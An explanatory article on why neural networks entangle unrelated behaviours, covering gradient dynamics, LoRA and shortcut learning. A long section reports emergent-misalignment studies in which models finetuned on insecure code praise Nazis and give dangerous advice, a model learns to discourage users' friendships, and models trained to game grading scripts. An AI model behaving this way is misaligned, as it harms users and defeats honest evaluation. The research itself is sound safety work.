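# Why neural networks learn entangled solutions that couple unrelated behaviours

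## What it means for two behaviours to be entangled

Two behaviours of a neural network are entangled when they depend on the same internal parts, so that changing one changes the other. People usually notice entanglement when they train a finished network a little further to teach it a new skill, which sometimes also changes behaviour unrelated to that skill. In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code and found that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations where nobody had mentioned code. A model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would have fitted the training data just as well. Researchers still disagree about why training couples behaviours in some cases and not in others.

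### Weights, activations and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of other numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers in the tables are called weights, or parameters, and stay fixed while the network is in use. The lists are called activations and depend on the input. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

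Training adjusts a network's weights, usually by gradient descent. This method measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, a number called the loss. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. The loss covers only examples in the training set, so unless someone adds a term for it, the procedure doesn't account for how the network behaves on other inputs.

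A language model goes through training at least twice. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In finetuning, the same procedure continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, specific dataset, typically thousands of requests paired with the answers the trainer wants.

Most single neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so finding the part that handles a given idea is hard. Researchers now usually model a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the planned output that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. If d is such a direction (of length 1) and h is the current list of activations, h·d measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding a multiple of d to h, called steering, turns the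 feature up, and subtracting (h·d)d from h, called ablation, removes it. Sharkey and colleagues regard it as well supported that networks represent some concepts as directions, but say that some models do not represent all concepts like this. A network can also hold more features than it has dimensions, in which case some of the directions must overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a very large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps all but a few directions switched off for any one input. Researchers then look at which texts switch a given direction on and, if those texts share a theme, treat the direction as a feature representing that theme. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million directions for Anthropic's language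 model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features that respond both to concrete cases of an idea and to discussion of it, such as code with security holes and abstract discussion of security holes. Through such features, training on code could affect how a model behaves on other kinds of text. But the dictionaries lose a good deal of the information in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

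### LoRA

Full finetuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which takes less. Let W be a weight matrix with d rows and k columns. The trainer freezes W and trains only two added matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is called the LoRA rank. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged.

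A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and full finetuning may change all of them. At rank 1, B is a single column of 4,096 numbers and A is a single row of 4,096, so the update has 8,192 parameters, roughly one for every two thousand entries of the matrix. Each further rank adds 8,192 parameters. At rank 32, a common choice in the experiments on insecure code, the update has 262,144 parameters, still under 2% of the number in the full matrix.

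The rank of an update limits what it can do as well as how many parameters it has. If b is the single column of a rank-1 update and a is its single row, the update adds b(a·x) to the layer's output for an input x. For every input, it can therefore only move that layer's output along one direction, b, in proportion to how far the input points along another direction, a. A rank-32 update has 32 such pairs of directions.

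LoRA's low-rank updates are often enough. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for adapting GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. More recently, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full finetuning, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. (Even rank 1, applied to all the matrices of a model with 8 billion parameters, adds about 3 million trainable parameters.) The supervised experiments compared the methods by loss, which measures how well each fitted the data. Two updates can reach the same loss and still make the model behave differently on inputs the data do not cover.

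### Testing for entanglement

A network's outputs alone do not reveal whether it has entangled two behaviours, and the entanglement may show only when someone tries to change one of them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture of a skull but differ greatly inside. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary gradient descent. Varying the weights of the evolved network was far better at changing one meaningful aspect of the picture at a time, while in the other network those aspects were entangled. The paper illustrates the problem with an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage behind her. The networks compared are toys that each produce a single image, and the paper argues a position more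 than it establishes a general law.

To test whether a trained skill is entangled with another behaviour, researchers have to change the skill and measure the other behaviour, then do the reverse. They can change the skill by training it further, training it away, or ablating the features or weights it uses. If an intervention changes one behaviour but not the other, the network's solutions for them are separate, at least with respect to that intervention. If every intervention changes both, the solution is entangled. This second conclusion is less certain, because one clean dissociation proves that separation is possible, while repeated failures may only mean that nobody has found the right intervention yet.

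Testing in both directions matters because a coupling can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), which measures how training one trait into a language model affects its other traits, reports that eliciting spitefulness shifts a model's reasoning style far more than eliciting the reasoning style shifts spitefulness. Testing only the effect of reasoning style on spitefulness would have made the two look nearly independent.

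People often use "entanglement" to mean overlapping representations, a shared mechanism or correlated behaviour without distinguishing them, but each can occur without the others. Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes prices in euros and signs off formally whenever a customer writes in German. The two behaviours correlate almost perfectly because the same messages trigger both, yet they may use different features and different weights. In that case, retraining the chatbot to sign off informally would not stop it quoting prices in euros.

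The same chatbot uses one adding circuit to total orders and to work out delivery dates, so damaging that circuit makes both skills fail. The two behaviours can share this mechanism even if the features for "order" and "delivery" are orthogonal and customers' requests for totals are uncorrelated with their requests for dates.

Now suppose the features for refund requests and gift wrapping overlap, with their directions 60 degrees apart. A message purely about gift wrapping then scores 1 on its own direction and 0.5 on the refund direction. If separate weights produce the two replies, and each reply starts only above 0.6, the refund reply stays off. Ablating the refund direction entirely lowers the gift-wrapping score from 1 to 0.75, so the gift-wrapping reply still starts. The behaviours are therefore independent even though their representations overlap, but with a threshold below 0.5 the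 message would trigger both replies.

Of these cases, only the adding circuit is an entangled solution, and it is also a sensible design. The ideal network that Kumar and colleagues describe would have exactly one adder and use it everywhere. They object only to tying together things that ought to vary independently.

The distinctions matter outside toy examples too, because a language model can couple two behaviours before they show any correlation. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One of them, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training on the documents about Ducky, the model discouraged friendships at a measured rate of 0%, so a search for a correlation would have found nothing. But when the researchers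 then finetuned it on the rubber-duck style alone, it began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, the untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. The same finetuning without the documents did not produce it, and finetuning on similar but different habits produced it at most 10% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues also checked whether overlapping directions could account for this. Steering the model along the rubber-duck direction, with no further training, brought out the hostility to friendship in up to 70% of answers. When they removed the part of that direction that lay along the friendship direction, the rate still reached 60%. Directions estimated from a few hundred answers are imperfect, and the check covers only linear overlap, but such overlap evidently does not fully explain the coupling. The coupling could also be broken.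 When they first trained the friendship habit away, the model could still learn the duck style and the habit stayed at 0%, but this required knowing in advance which habit to remove.

Forgetting differs from entanglement, although finetuning can cause both. An assistant that speaks good French and then trains for weeks on chemistry problems in English may lose some of its French. Training on English contract law would have had much the same effect, because the old skill suffers when weights it relied on move, almost regardless of what the model is learning. In an entangled solution, the side effect depends on which skill the model learned, and it may be a new behaviour rather than a loss. A control run on harmless data of the same form can help distinguish the two. Damage in both runs suggests forgetting, while a change that appears only when the model learns the skill in question suggests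 entanglement.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues called their result "emergent misalignment", meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow harmful or faulty task. Their dataset, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces to earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, contains 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that has a security vulnerability. The flaws are ordinary, such as code open to SQL injection (a way of inserting unauthorised commands into a database) or files that any user of the machine can change. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) note in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* that the answers contain no comments disclosing the flaw and that no example states a harmful intent.

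Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that incoherent answers were not counted.

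The headline rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected after the fact because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had registered beforehand, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) stress in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower rate is the better guide to how often the model misbehaves on questions that weren't picked for their answers, and it is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned only on Python. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs.

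The experiment has two controls. In one, the model trains on secure answers to the same requests. In the other, it trains on the same insecure code, but the user asks for it openly and for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither control made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The second is more informative because it changes only the requests, which shows that training on vulnerable code is not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment.

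Later work found limits to that control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and again got near-zero misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. With the same note, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the teaching version did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. So the teaching frame greatly weakens the side effect in models where the effect is strong, on questions that do not resemble the training data. This is narrower than the claim people usually repeat,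 but it still shows that the framing matters.

Further finetuning can wear away the harmlessness an assistant learned earlier, but at least in the Qwen2.5 family, this erosion is not enough to make a model misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) roughly treats misalignment as this kind of forgetting, describing narrow finetuning as eroding a model's safety alignment. Drake and Eberstadt tried to separate erosion from movement towards misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. They measured how far each finetuned model had drifted back towards its state before safety training, and how far it had moved along a direction that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. The drift was large and nearly the same in all the models, whether they were finetuned on secure or insecure code. Only models finetuned on insecure code with LoRA moved towards misaligned answers. A fully finetuned model had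 eroded about as far as the others but gave misaligned answers 0.34% of the time, against 3.41% for its LoRA counterpart. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the misalignment direction from the LoRA models, so the measurements along it are less independent than one would like, but the difference in how often the models gave misaligned answers does not depend on that direction.

It is harder to say whether the result is a fully entangled solution in the sense of the test above. Nadaf took a small group of activation directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one and removed them throughout a finetuning run on harmful data. Misaligned answers on unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach also disappeared, as one would expect if both behaviours relied on the same features.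 But both were scored on the same alignment scale, so anything that raised alignment generally would have eliminated both. And removing the same directions from the finished model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

The insecure-code result is puzzling because the finetuning data are compatible with both a narrow change and a broad one. The finetuning loss is the sum of −log p(answer | request) over 6,000 coding requests. Imagine one model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged, and another that writes the same insecure code and is hostile to people. If they give the same probabilities to the training answers, their losses are exactly equal, because the sum includes no questions about wishes or money. Which change the model learns must therefore depend on the starting weights, the way the model represents things, or the path that gradient descent takes.

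In practice, too, training can come very close to the narrow solution before moving away from it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during finetuning. One of the two open models that reliably became misaligned was DeepSeek-V3.1. In two runs, it had learned 93% and 100% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still statistically indistinguishable from those of the secure-code control.

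## Which of the solutions that fit the data gradient descent finds

Gradient descent reaches a solution by taking small steps from the starting weights, without comparing the solutions that fit the data. A step that improves the answer to one request also changes the answers to others, because the same weights help produce them. A short calculation gives the size of these changes.

### How a step on one input changes the output on another

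Let f(x) be a single number that a network computes from an input x, such as a score for how likely it is to refuse a request. Its gradient, ∇f(x), lists how much f(x) would change per unit increase in each weight. Suppose the training target at x is y and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is (f(x) − y)∇f(x), so one step with learning rate η changes the weights by

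Δw = η (y − f(x)) ∇f(x).

A small change Δw in the weights changes the output at any other input x′ by about ∇f(x′)·Δw. Substituting the step gives

Δf(x′) ≈ η (y − f(x)) [∇f(x′)·∇f(x)].

The learning rate and the error at x are the same for every x′, so only the inner product of the two gradients determines how much the output at each x′ moves. The output at x′ moves in the same direction as the output at x if the inner product is positive, in the opposite direction if it is negative, and not at all if it is zero.

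*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies a version of this rule to language models. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the single inner product becomes a matrix of inner products, K(x′, x). The log-probabilities at x′ change by about −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y), where G is the gap between the model's probabilities at x and the target, and A is a correction that keeps the probabilities at x′ summing to one. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates the rule with a classifier of handwritten digits. One training step on a 4 raised the probability that the classifier would label a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its predictions for a 0. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests. The paper analyses only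 the first token of each reply, because the dynamics of a whole sequence are more complicated.

Under this rule, outputs are coupled by default. Two outputs stay independent only if their gradients are nearly orthogonal, which requires either that they depend on different weights or that their effects on shared weights cancel out. Gradients computed from real text are not random directions, which would almost always be nearly orthogonal in a space with billions of dimensions. In a model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf measured the cosine between the first step of finetuning and the gradient of a score for preferring misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The cosine, which is the inner product after scaling both directions to length 1, was 0.019 for finetuning on insecure code and 0.0000029 for a random direction.

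However, the cosine for harmless chat was 0.023, so most of the coupling in this model has nothing to do with harmful content. Insecure code did push the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material, by about 7% of their shared effect. The first step also predicted how far each question's score would move over the next 375 steps (the correlation was 0.77 to 0.80), but mainly because some questions' scores move more easily than others, whatever the training data.

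The rule leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size. These are negligible for one small step, but Ren notes that they can matter over a long run. The gradients also change as the weights do, so the sum of predictions made at the start may be wrong by the end. In a model whose output is linear in its weights, neither problem arises and the rule is exact.

### A model with two weights

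In a simple example, a linear model outputs a shift in tone. It has two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. The input to u is always 1. The input to v is s on medical prompts and 0 on all others, where s is how strongly the model represents the fact that a prompt is medical. The output is therefore u + s·v on medical prompts and u on all others. The model is finetuned only on medical prompts, with a target of 1.

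Every pair of weights with u + s·v = 1 fits these data perfectly. The pair (0, 1/s) is a separate solution, which leaves other prompts as they were, while (1, 0) shifts all prompts equally. Gradient descent reaches neither, because every step moves the weights along (1, s), the gradient of the output on a medical prompt. With s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.1, 0.1), which shifts medical prompts by 0.2 and other prompts by 0.1. The second step takes them to (0.18, 0.18), and the shifts grow to 0.36 and 0.18. The weights converge to (0.5, 0.5).

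For any s, the final weights must be a multiple of (1, s) that also satisfies u + s·v = 1. Only (1, s)/(1 + s²) meets both conditions, so training shifts the output on other prompts by 1/(1 + s²). This shift is 0.8 for s = 0.5, 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.2 for s = 2. It shrinks as the model represents "medical" more strongly, but never reaches zero.

This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect fits, which makes it the minimum-norm solution. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general theorem that when a linear model has more weights than independent training examples, gradient descent from zero with small enough steps converges to the minimum-norm fit. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) explains that this happens because the steps never leave the space spanned by the training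 inputs, which contains only one perfect fit. From a starting point other than zero, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit nearest to that point. In finetuning, this would be the smallest sufficient change to the pretrained weights, and that change is usually spread over every weight that can help, including those that other behaviours use.

If the training data also includes other prompts with a target of 0, a perfect fit requires u = 0. The only one left is (0, 1/s), which has no leak. With s = 1, equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt and very small steps, though, the shift on other prompts first rises to about 0.27, when the shift on medical prompts is about 0.72, and then falls back towards zero. Stopping training early would therefore leave part of the leak in place.

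The model could have separated the two kinds of prompt, because it had enough parameters and an input that distinguished them. But the medical data contained no example on which the leak increased the loss.

Adding such examples works less well in language models. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited amount of alignment data to prevent emergent misalignment and similar side effects. Mixing those data into the training set was not enough. Penalising the model for departing from its original output probabilities on those data worked better, but across the methods, better alignment consistently came with lower capability. One likely reason adding examples works less well than in the two-weight model is that real prompts vary in many ways, so a small sample leaves most of the shared weights unconstrained. In the two-weight model,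 other prompts vary in only one way, so a single example fixes the shared weight.

The size of the leak also depends on the optimizer. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) points out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, may reach a different solution from ordinary gradient descent. In the two-weight model, coordinate descent would stop at (1, 0) if it changed u first and at (0, 1/s) if it changed v first. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. When the training set contains only medical prompts, this makes u and v move equally whatever the value of s, and the leak is 1/(1 + s).

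The way the model combines its weights matters too. Multiplying weights together is a crude stand-in for stacking layers. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) replaces each weight in a linear model with the product of two trained numbers that start near zero. A step on either number is proportional to the other, so a product that gets ahead also grows faster. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent then favours a small sum of absolute weights instead of a small sum of squares, which puts nearly all the work on a few of them. In the two-weight model, the stronger cue takes everything. These are the leaks when the model trains on medical prompts alone:

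| Size of the medical input (s) | Gradient descent | Adam | Each weight a product of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | close to 0 |

### How contrasting data change what a trait depends on

Adding other prompts to the two-weight model removes the leak, but it also increases the weight on the medical cue. With s = 1, v rises from 0.5 to 1 as u falls to 0. An input that somehow carried the medical cue without the "any prompt" cue would then shift by 1, twice as much as before. So harmless examples can strengthen a behaviour on some inputs by weakening it on others.

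Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found this effect in real networks. In their experiments, every training example with a given trait also had two cues, the task itself (such as naming a bird) and an incidental marker (such as a user called Michael). They then added contrasting examples with the same task but neither the marker nor the trait. They present the results mainly as a warning to people who audit training data piece by piece, but the results also bear on entanglement, because the same examples can tie a trait to either the task or the marker, depending on what else is in the training set.

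Their explanation is a regression with one weight for the task and one for the marker, plus a penalty λ on the squared weights that keeps the model near its starting point. If the task cue has strength φ and the marker has strength s, training on the marked examples alone assigns the marker at most s²/(φ² + s²) of the trait. This is the same split as in the two-weight model, where φ is 1. A name is a small part of a prompt, so s is much smaller than φ and the task takes nearly all of the trait. An ordinary chat message that mentions Michael then shows almost none of it. With n marked and m contrasting examples, the marker's share becomes

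L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m)),

where a = λ/φ², c = λ/s², and q measures how closely the contrasting examples match the task, from 0 to 1. Clarke and colleagues plot this for a = 50 and c = 1,500, values that they chose for illustration. With 5,000 marked examples and no contrasting ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched contrasting examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

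The clearest test used a small classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its training set contained 500 images of digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network read 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no patch, so it had tied the label to the shapes of the digits. It read only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never read digits without the patch as 7. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered that share to 6.2%, so the quantity of added data alone did not explain the rise.

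In a language model, the trait can be much broader than a label. Earlier work found that finetuning GPT-4.1 on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book made it answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Clarke and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 such examples with the name Michael in front of each. The model showed the nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. General instruction data had no such effect. The judge that detected the persona was lenient, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap between users.

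A third experiment tested misalignment. In the marked examples, an assistant games the stated grading criterion on small, harmless tasks, under an instruction that only passing the grading script matters. This is inoculation prompting, a method that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced, which requests an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns less of it. The contrasting examples are the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Every training set had 970 examples. After training on marked examples only, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the grading instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were marked, the rate was 15.7% under the grading instruction but only 4.5% under the ordinary one.

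So a fifth as many examples of cheating produced more than twice as much misalignment, as one would expect if the contrast had moved the trait from the type of task to the instruction. The evidence is weaker than in the other two experiments because it comes from one small model with three runs per setting, and the rates are the highest each run reached. The regression also doesn't explain why learning to game a grading script should make a model misaligned.

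Measurements inside Qwen3-8B support the account more directly. The marked examples were lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written for Michael while instructed to answer in German. Training on the marked lists alone moved the model's activations a little towards German for every user, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for others, and the model kept answering in English. When contrasting lists were included, the shift for Michael was 600 units, compared with 736 from the instruction itself, and the shift for other users was almost at right angles to the German direction. According to Anthropic, this kind of transfer through unrelated data, called subliminal learning, occurs only between models that share a base model. The digit and bird experiments do not rely on it.

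Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, and some of their results contradict it. It predicts that training on marked examples alone can never make the trait depend much on the marker, but in another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, a large enough set of marked lists did. The regression also leaves out the optimizer. When the researchers repeated the bird experiment with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of a variant of Adam, the persona appeared about as often for other users (10.1%) as for Michael (8.8%). The two-weight model offers a possible explanation. A weak cue has a small gradient, so plain gradient descent changes its weight slowly, and Adam removes this disadvantage. But the runs with plain gradient descent may also have been too short.

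### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

For a deep network, the linear picture assumes that the gradients do not change during finetuning. This can be reasonable, because finetuning often moves the weights only a short way. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the assumption on 14 language tasks. It often held when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which the models had learned to do in pretraining. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, proved a bound on the gap between a finetuned model and its linear approximation. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights keeps the gap small, but too strong a penalty can make the model worse at its task. Ordinary finetuning has no such penalty and is not always close to linear.

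The couplings between behaviours change when the gradients change. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that one example's influence on another in a toy model can rise, fall and even switch sign as the network learns in stages.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in models finetuned on insecure code. They scored each code example, secure or insecure, by how well its gradient aligned with the gradients of harmful answers that the finetuned model gave to unrelated questions. In a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time after finetuning, compared with 43.1% before (chance is 50%). In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the figure rose only from 55.2% to 60.4%.

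In the Mistral model, then, the coupling specific to insecure code seems to have formed during finetuning. But the measure is fragile. It uses compressed gradients from the last four blocks of layers, and when the finetuned Qwen model scored Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the figure fell to 24.7%, far below chance. Nadaf did find a difference between insecure code and its teaching version at the first step, but it was so small that comparing individual examples could easily miss it.

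The timing of side effects is also hard to reconcile with the two-weight model. When that model trains on medical prompts alone, the leak is a fixed fraction of the trained shift throughout. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the insecure-code skill before its answers to other questions changed detectably. The coupling may have grown only later, or the probabilities of misaligned answers may have been rising from the start but still been too low for such answers to appear. Grading finished answers can't distinguish these possibilities, but tracking the probabilities throughout training could.

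The minimum-norm bias is only approximate in networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies models with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In such a model, the minimum-norm solution is a linear fit to only some of the training examples, and which ones can depend on the data. Language models also minimize the negative log-probability of the right token instead of the squared error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that with such losses, the starting weights stop mattering in the limit of endless training. Finetuning stops long before that, so the pretrained weights still influence which solution it reaches.

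Changing the path of training may not be enough to reach a separate solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow finetuning task to look for other solutions. No strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. A search on one task cannot rule out such a solution, but it suggests that changing the schedule is not an easy way to find one.

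The two-weight model also takes the strength of each cue, s, as given. A deep network has to build its own cues, and if two of them predict the training answers equally well, the one that is easier to compute has an early advantage in training.

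## Shortcut learning: why the easier cue wins

A network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can do well by using the background, because most photographs of waterbirds also show water. It will then misclassify a duck in a field. The background is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Shortcuts pose the same problem as narrow finetuning in a simpler form, since several solutions fit the data with nearly the same training loss. They are easier to study because researchers can create the cues and test a network on images where the cues point to different answers.

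### Predictivity and availability

A cue's predictivity is how often it gives the right answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two independently in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

The researchers created artificial data in which each example has one of two labels and two hidden numbers, a core cue and a shortcut cue. The sign of the core cue predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut cue does so at most that often. The researchers multiplied each cue by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor, then added the results to form the network's input. Amplifying the shortcut makes it a larger part of the input without making it more informative. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of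 cue values, including many where the two cues predict different labels. Because the shortcut carries some information about the label, they measured how much more a network relied on it than the statistically optimal classifier would.

When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often than the core cue. This was clear, for example, when the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue. The bias toward the amplified cue was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear ones. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

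Linear networks show almost no bias when trained on thousands of noisy examples in which the cues often disagree. Such data determine the best weight for each cue, and a linear model can compensate for a faint cue with a large weight. The linear model in the two-weight example did rely more on the stronger cue, but its cues always agreed during training, so the data did not determine how much weight each should get.

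For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues also derived that the cue with the larger product a·μ has more influence, where a is the cue's amplification and μ grows with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the less predictive cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as amplified. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the influence measure, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

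The bias also appeared in images. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the colour of a large circle compared with that of a small square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. In bird photographs where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, making the background more predictive sharply lowered accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background, far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy.

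### When every cue is equally good

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made every cue equally predictive. Their training images showed simple objects whose colour, scale, shape and orientation always changed together, so that, say, every object with the first label was a small red square. Any one cue was enough to get every training label right. The researchers then tested the networks on mixed images, such as a small blue triangle, for which different cues gave different labels.

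Nearly all the answers from a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer followed colour, with little variation across ten random starting points. The ResNet also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, the networks followed scale instead. On photographs of faces, they favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, though less strongly.

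The order matches how complex the cues are. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity by finding the smallest ResNet that could label the images by that cue with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

The networks could represent the other solutions. Training on every combination of cues, labelled by shape, produced a network that used shape and also fitted the original training set. But when the researchers disturbed its weights enough and retrained it on the original set, it came to use colour instead. They conclude that solutions based on simple cues fill much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to reach them.

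### How an early lead becomes permanent

Explanations based on the volume of weight space leave out what happens during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the training of a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two numbers match, so neither number alone predicts it. The third number equals the label in most examples, so it is the shortcut.

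Early in training, the weights on the shortcut and on the true rule grow at a similar proportional rate. But each step also directly increases the weights on the shortcut, by about √d times as much as those on the rule, because a single weight on the shortcut is enough to reduce the loss. The network soon uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently. The gradient from an example shrinks exponentially as confidence grows, so little gradient remains for learning the rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow it and zero on the exceptions. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to have learned the rule if the shortcut were absent.

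The outcome changed in simulations with more exceptions to the shortcut. The shortcut grew stronger, then weakened somewhat, and several neurons learned the true rule. The exceptions led the network to add the rule in a separate group of neurons, but it never fully lost the shortcut.

According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), the same process occurs in language models, which can often predict a piece of text from a memorised phrase, its style or its topic. Once a model has captured one such cue, its loss drops, even if the model has not learned the deeper features.

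### Simplicity as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple cues as a trade-off between two lengths. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

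total = length of the rule + N × (average bits per label, given the rule).

On this account, training finds the rule with the smallest total. As N grows, that rule changes from a short, inaccurate one to a long, accurate one.

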